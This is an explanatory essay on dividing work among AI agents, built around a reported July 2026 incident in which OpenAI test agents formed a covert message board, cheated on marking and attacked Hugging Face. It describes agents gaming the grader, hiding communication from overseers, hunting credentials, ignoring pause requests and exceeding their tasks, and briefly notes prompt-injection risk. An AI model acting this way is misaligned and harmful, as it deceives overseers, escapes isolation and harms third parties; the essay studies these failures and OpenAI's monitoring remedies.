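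This fits the comparison between Ann and Ben and the single controller. A model with all the documents in its context can in principle do whatever a group could do by dividing them up. It also doesn't have to rely on a helper's summary, which may leave out a detail that turns out to matter. The exception fits too, because a model that can't use a long context well doesn't effectively have all the information.

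The equal-budget result is about question answering, so it doesn't settle what happens when agents have to act in the world. A firm that replaces its helpers with one model may also lose things that a score for correct answers doesn't measure, such as speed. If each of ten documents takes six minutes to read, ten helpers can finish in six minutes, while one model reading them in turn needs an hour.

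Another reason to divide work between models is secrecy. A hospital might let one model read patients' records and pass only totals to a second model that browses the internet. If a single model does both jobs, a malicious web page could manipulate it into revealing the records.

Separate reviewers can also catch errors that the others miss. If three reviewers each miss 10 per cent of errors, independently of one another, only 0.1 per cent of errors get past all three. But three copies of one model may have the same blind spot and could all miss the same 10 per cent, in which case they provide little more protection than one reviewer.

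### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work on its own task in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of the incident. OpenAI also let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examine the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, and they report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

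The trouble began with tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved and that may have had no solution. These made up 198 of the test's 898 tasks, but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed while looking that they shared a software store with other agents. They used it as a message board by writing messages as folder names.

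On the evening of 8 July, one agent posted a request for help on what became the main board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They gave themselves names and addressed at least 24,000 messages to particular agents. The messages were often so terse that an outsider could hardly follow them, but other agents seemed to understand them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

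New conventions sometimes had several inventors. One agent set up a personal mailbox that nobody used. About five hours later another agent set one up, apparently without knowing about the first, and the practice spread after others saw and copied it. Similar models can have the same idea independently, so a shared habit doesn't always show that agents have communicated.

An agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 started the main board. About ten hours after its first message, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget appeared, and PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes so that it could take over the research. This successor became a coordinator and, while active, sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could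 be traced back to this successor.

Different agents specialized in searching for credentials, building shared tools or coordinating the others. They posted "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a proposal. In one case, a shared file disappeared and the agent responsible for it didn't reply. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to replace the file without permission. It looked at what the team had done before, announced a countdown, and acted when nobody objected. The agent responsible for the file later returned and thanked the teammate.

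When agents disagreed, a veto sometimes stopped one from acting. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset to request access. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped it. But a third agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody answered. Agents also overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. OpenAI concludes that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

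On 13 July an agent accidentally posted a message under another agent's name and triggered an action nobody wanted. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically so others could check who sent them. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. The signatures only helped if recipients checked them, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking.

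### One agent, a team or a crowd?

The conditions for a group agent discussed earlier concern joint options, common goals and joint procedures. The agents certainly had joint options that none of them had alone. Each agent stopped running when it submitted its answer, so it could never see how the marking program treated that answer. On the board, some agents agreed that, before stopping, they would leave scripts to report to the others. One script sent back the beginning of the command that ran the marking program, which no agent could have learned alone, however long it ran.

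Their goals overlapped, but they weren't identical. Each agent had its own task to pass, and those with impossible tasks shared an interest in finding a general way to fool the marking program. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons:

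| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **Information about the marking program, or access to it** | 97 |
| **Solutions or other agents' records** | 89 |
| **Shared infrastructure or credentials** | 66 |
| **General exploration** | 44 |
| **An assignment or the division of labour** | 25 |
| **Helping other agents** | 21 |

Most of the 100 agents apparently joined because they expected to learn something useful, and only a minority mentioned an assignment or a wish to help. These look more like the reasons of a crowd than of a team. People running for the same exit share an aim, but each would run there without the others.

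The better evidence for a team is that some agents ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing. One was reluctant and tried to delay, but apparently ran its experiment after another agent pressed it to keep its promise. In its reasoning, it mentioned fairness and the value of the result to many others.

These sacrifices were often smaller than they look, because many agents had already seen an answer obtained by cheating and believed that the marking program would disqualify them for it. The reluctant agent was in this position. So was another agent, which gave up a very large remaining budget after reasoning that its chances might already be close to zero. By contrast, the agent that first suggested the reporting scripts thought it would probably pass. It removed its own script minutes before submitting, because the risk to its score outweighed the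 benefit.

The agents' procedures, such as holds and vetoes, worked only when the agents involved chose to respect them, and nobody could enforce them. A single controller with 1,200 bodies might still make mistakes, but it would have little reason to ask itself for proof of identity or ignore its own requests to pause. The evidence fits a crowd with some temporary teams better than it fits one large agent.

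If agents are counted by their weights instead, there were only two, because about 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same unreleased research model and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released. Sharing weights helps to explain why so many agents behaved alike. Of 533 agents that were already using the board when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined the attack. But the copies had different tasks, budgets and histories, which led some to coordinate, some to take orders and at least one to refuse to take part.

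One way to separate the effects of shared weights from those of communication would be to block the board and let the agents continue. Something roughly like this happened early on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Activity then fell sharply, but so many ordinary participants had also stopped that the drop doesn't show how much the remaining agents had depended on the coordinators.

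It is also unclear how much the coordination helped. The agents never found a general way to fool the marking program during the period Wijk and colleagues studied. They wrongly believed that OpenAI's version would check how they had obtained their answers, when agents that had found the expected answer by cheating could have submitted it and passed. Exchanging tens of thousands of messages didn't correct this mistake, and may have made it more convincing.

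Another weakness in the evidence about coordination is that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their analysis, although instances of that model had taken part in the incident. They checked some of its work by hand and warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

### Does a language-model agent stay the same agent?

Calling the group a crowd of 1,200 assumes that its members can be counted. Arguably, language-model agents have no stable *identity conditions*, meaning there is no rule for deciding whether an agent at one time is the same agent as one at another. The same puzzles arise for people, but mostly in thought experiments about duplication or memory loss, whereas copying and resetting are routine for software.

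PHASEONE10841 and its successor had the same task and, after the handover, much of the same knowledge. PHASEONE10841 was still running later that day, when it tested another agent's discovery. If shared notes and a shared purpose make two runs the same agent, then the successor was PHASEONE10841 under another name, and one agent was running in two places with different contexts. The successor chose its name to distinguish itself from its predecessor.

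Counting by context has the opposite problem. Some of the agents' virtual computers crashed and restarted from an earlier state, which also returned the agents' memories to that state. Their messages stayed on the board, so an agent could then read messages that it had written but no longer remembered. If identity requires continuous memory, the reset replaced one agent with another. If it doesn't, we need some other reason to treat the agent after the reset as the author of those messages.

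A name doesn't settle the matter either, since any agent could post under any name. A signature is harder to forge, but it proves only that the sender has the key. An agent that handed its notes to a successor could hand over the key as well.

The incident also gives some evidence against the sceptical view. Wijk and colleagues were unsure at first whether each name on the board belonged to one agent, but once they had nearly all the transcripts, they found that it usually did. They traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to an agent that had probably written the message or the script that produced it. For a few days, the agents were distinct enough for other agents to address them and for investigators to follow what they did.

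This is enough to reconstruct events, but promises and penalties require more. If an agent promises to help tomorrow, the other party needs to know who will owe the help if the agent restarts without its memory or splits into two copies. Shutting down an agent that breaks the rules may also achieve little if its successor already has its notes. Studying the whole system, including the weights, the instances, the files they share and their permissions, can avoid some of these problems. That approach requires a record of what passed between PHASEONE10841 and its successor, but not a verdict on whether they were one agent.

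### Testing the system as well as the model

Testing each agent alone can miss what a group can do. Suppose that getting round a restriction takes three discoveries, and that an agent has a 1 per cent chance of making each one, independently. An agent working alone makes all three only one time in a million, so a thousand separate tests would almost certainly show no agent getting round the restriction. But if 1,200 agents search independently and share what they find, each discovery has a better than 99.99 per cent chance of being made by at least one of them, and the group will almost certainly have all three. The chance is lower if the agents are copies that all search in the same places.

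Restraint doesn't combine in the same way. One agent on the board recognized the attack as malicious and decided to avoid it, but its decision didn't stop the others. As in the game with two buttons, the attack can still happen if another agent acts. A test in which 99 per cent of instances refuse a harmful request is therefore less reassuring when 1,200 instances can pass the request around.

Communication also spoils tests of individual ability. OpenAI wanted to know what each model could do by itself, but when an agent uses other agents' discoveries, its score partly reflects their work. The results are no longer independent samples either, because one agent's discovery can affect hundreds of others.

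A safety test of a model's weights in one setting can give a poor estimate of how the same weights will behave in another. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents could become more likely to join the board as their tasks got harder and they did more reasoning, so a short test with easy tasks might never produce the behaviour. After the incident, OpenAI also measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the surrounding software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products.

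One agent's transcript can be enough to reveal that others are involved, because an agent that reads a message board usually mentions it in its reasoning. OpenAI now has models monitor agents' reasoning and actions, and estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI designed the monitoring with hindsight, so the estimate doesn't show that the monitoring would catch a different kind of group activity. The company also plans to expand its training and testing of interactions between agents, and to treat unauthorized coordination between them as a reason to escalate an incident.

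The choice of unit also affects the remedy. In early July, before the attack, OpenAI rebuilt the software store to fix a security problem, which happened to erase an earlier message board. Agents had a new one within three days. Erasing the board removed the group's records and channels, but not the models' tendency to look for such channels. OpenAI thinks this tendency grew out of training in which models used an approved tool to work together, and that later training reinforced it when agents improvised their own channels. That suggests the remedy lies in the weights and with the people who decide how to train them. But the agents also needed a shared place to write, which suggests it lies with the people who ran the infrastructure too. After the incident, OpenAI acted on both the model and the infrastructure: it withdrew the research model and began to isolate its test environments more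 strictly.

OpenAI's own staff also knew different things. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert linked it to agents using the software store as a message board, and the on-call team advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. When the store failed a week later, the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the board or understand what the communication meant. The company had the information in the sense that some employees did, but the people handling the outage couldn't act on it. OpenAI says it will now specify which teams must join the response to such an incident and who has the authority to stop the agents.
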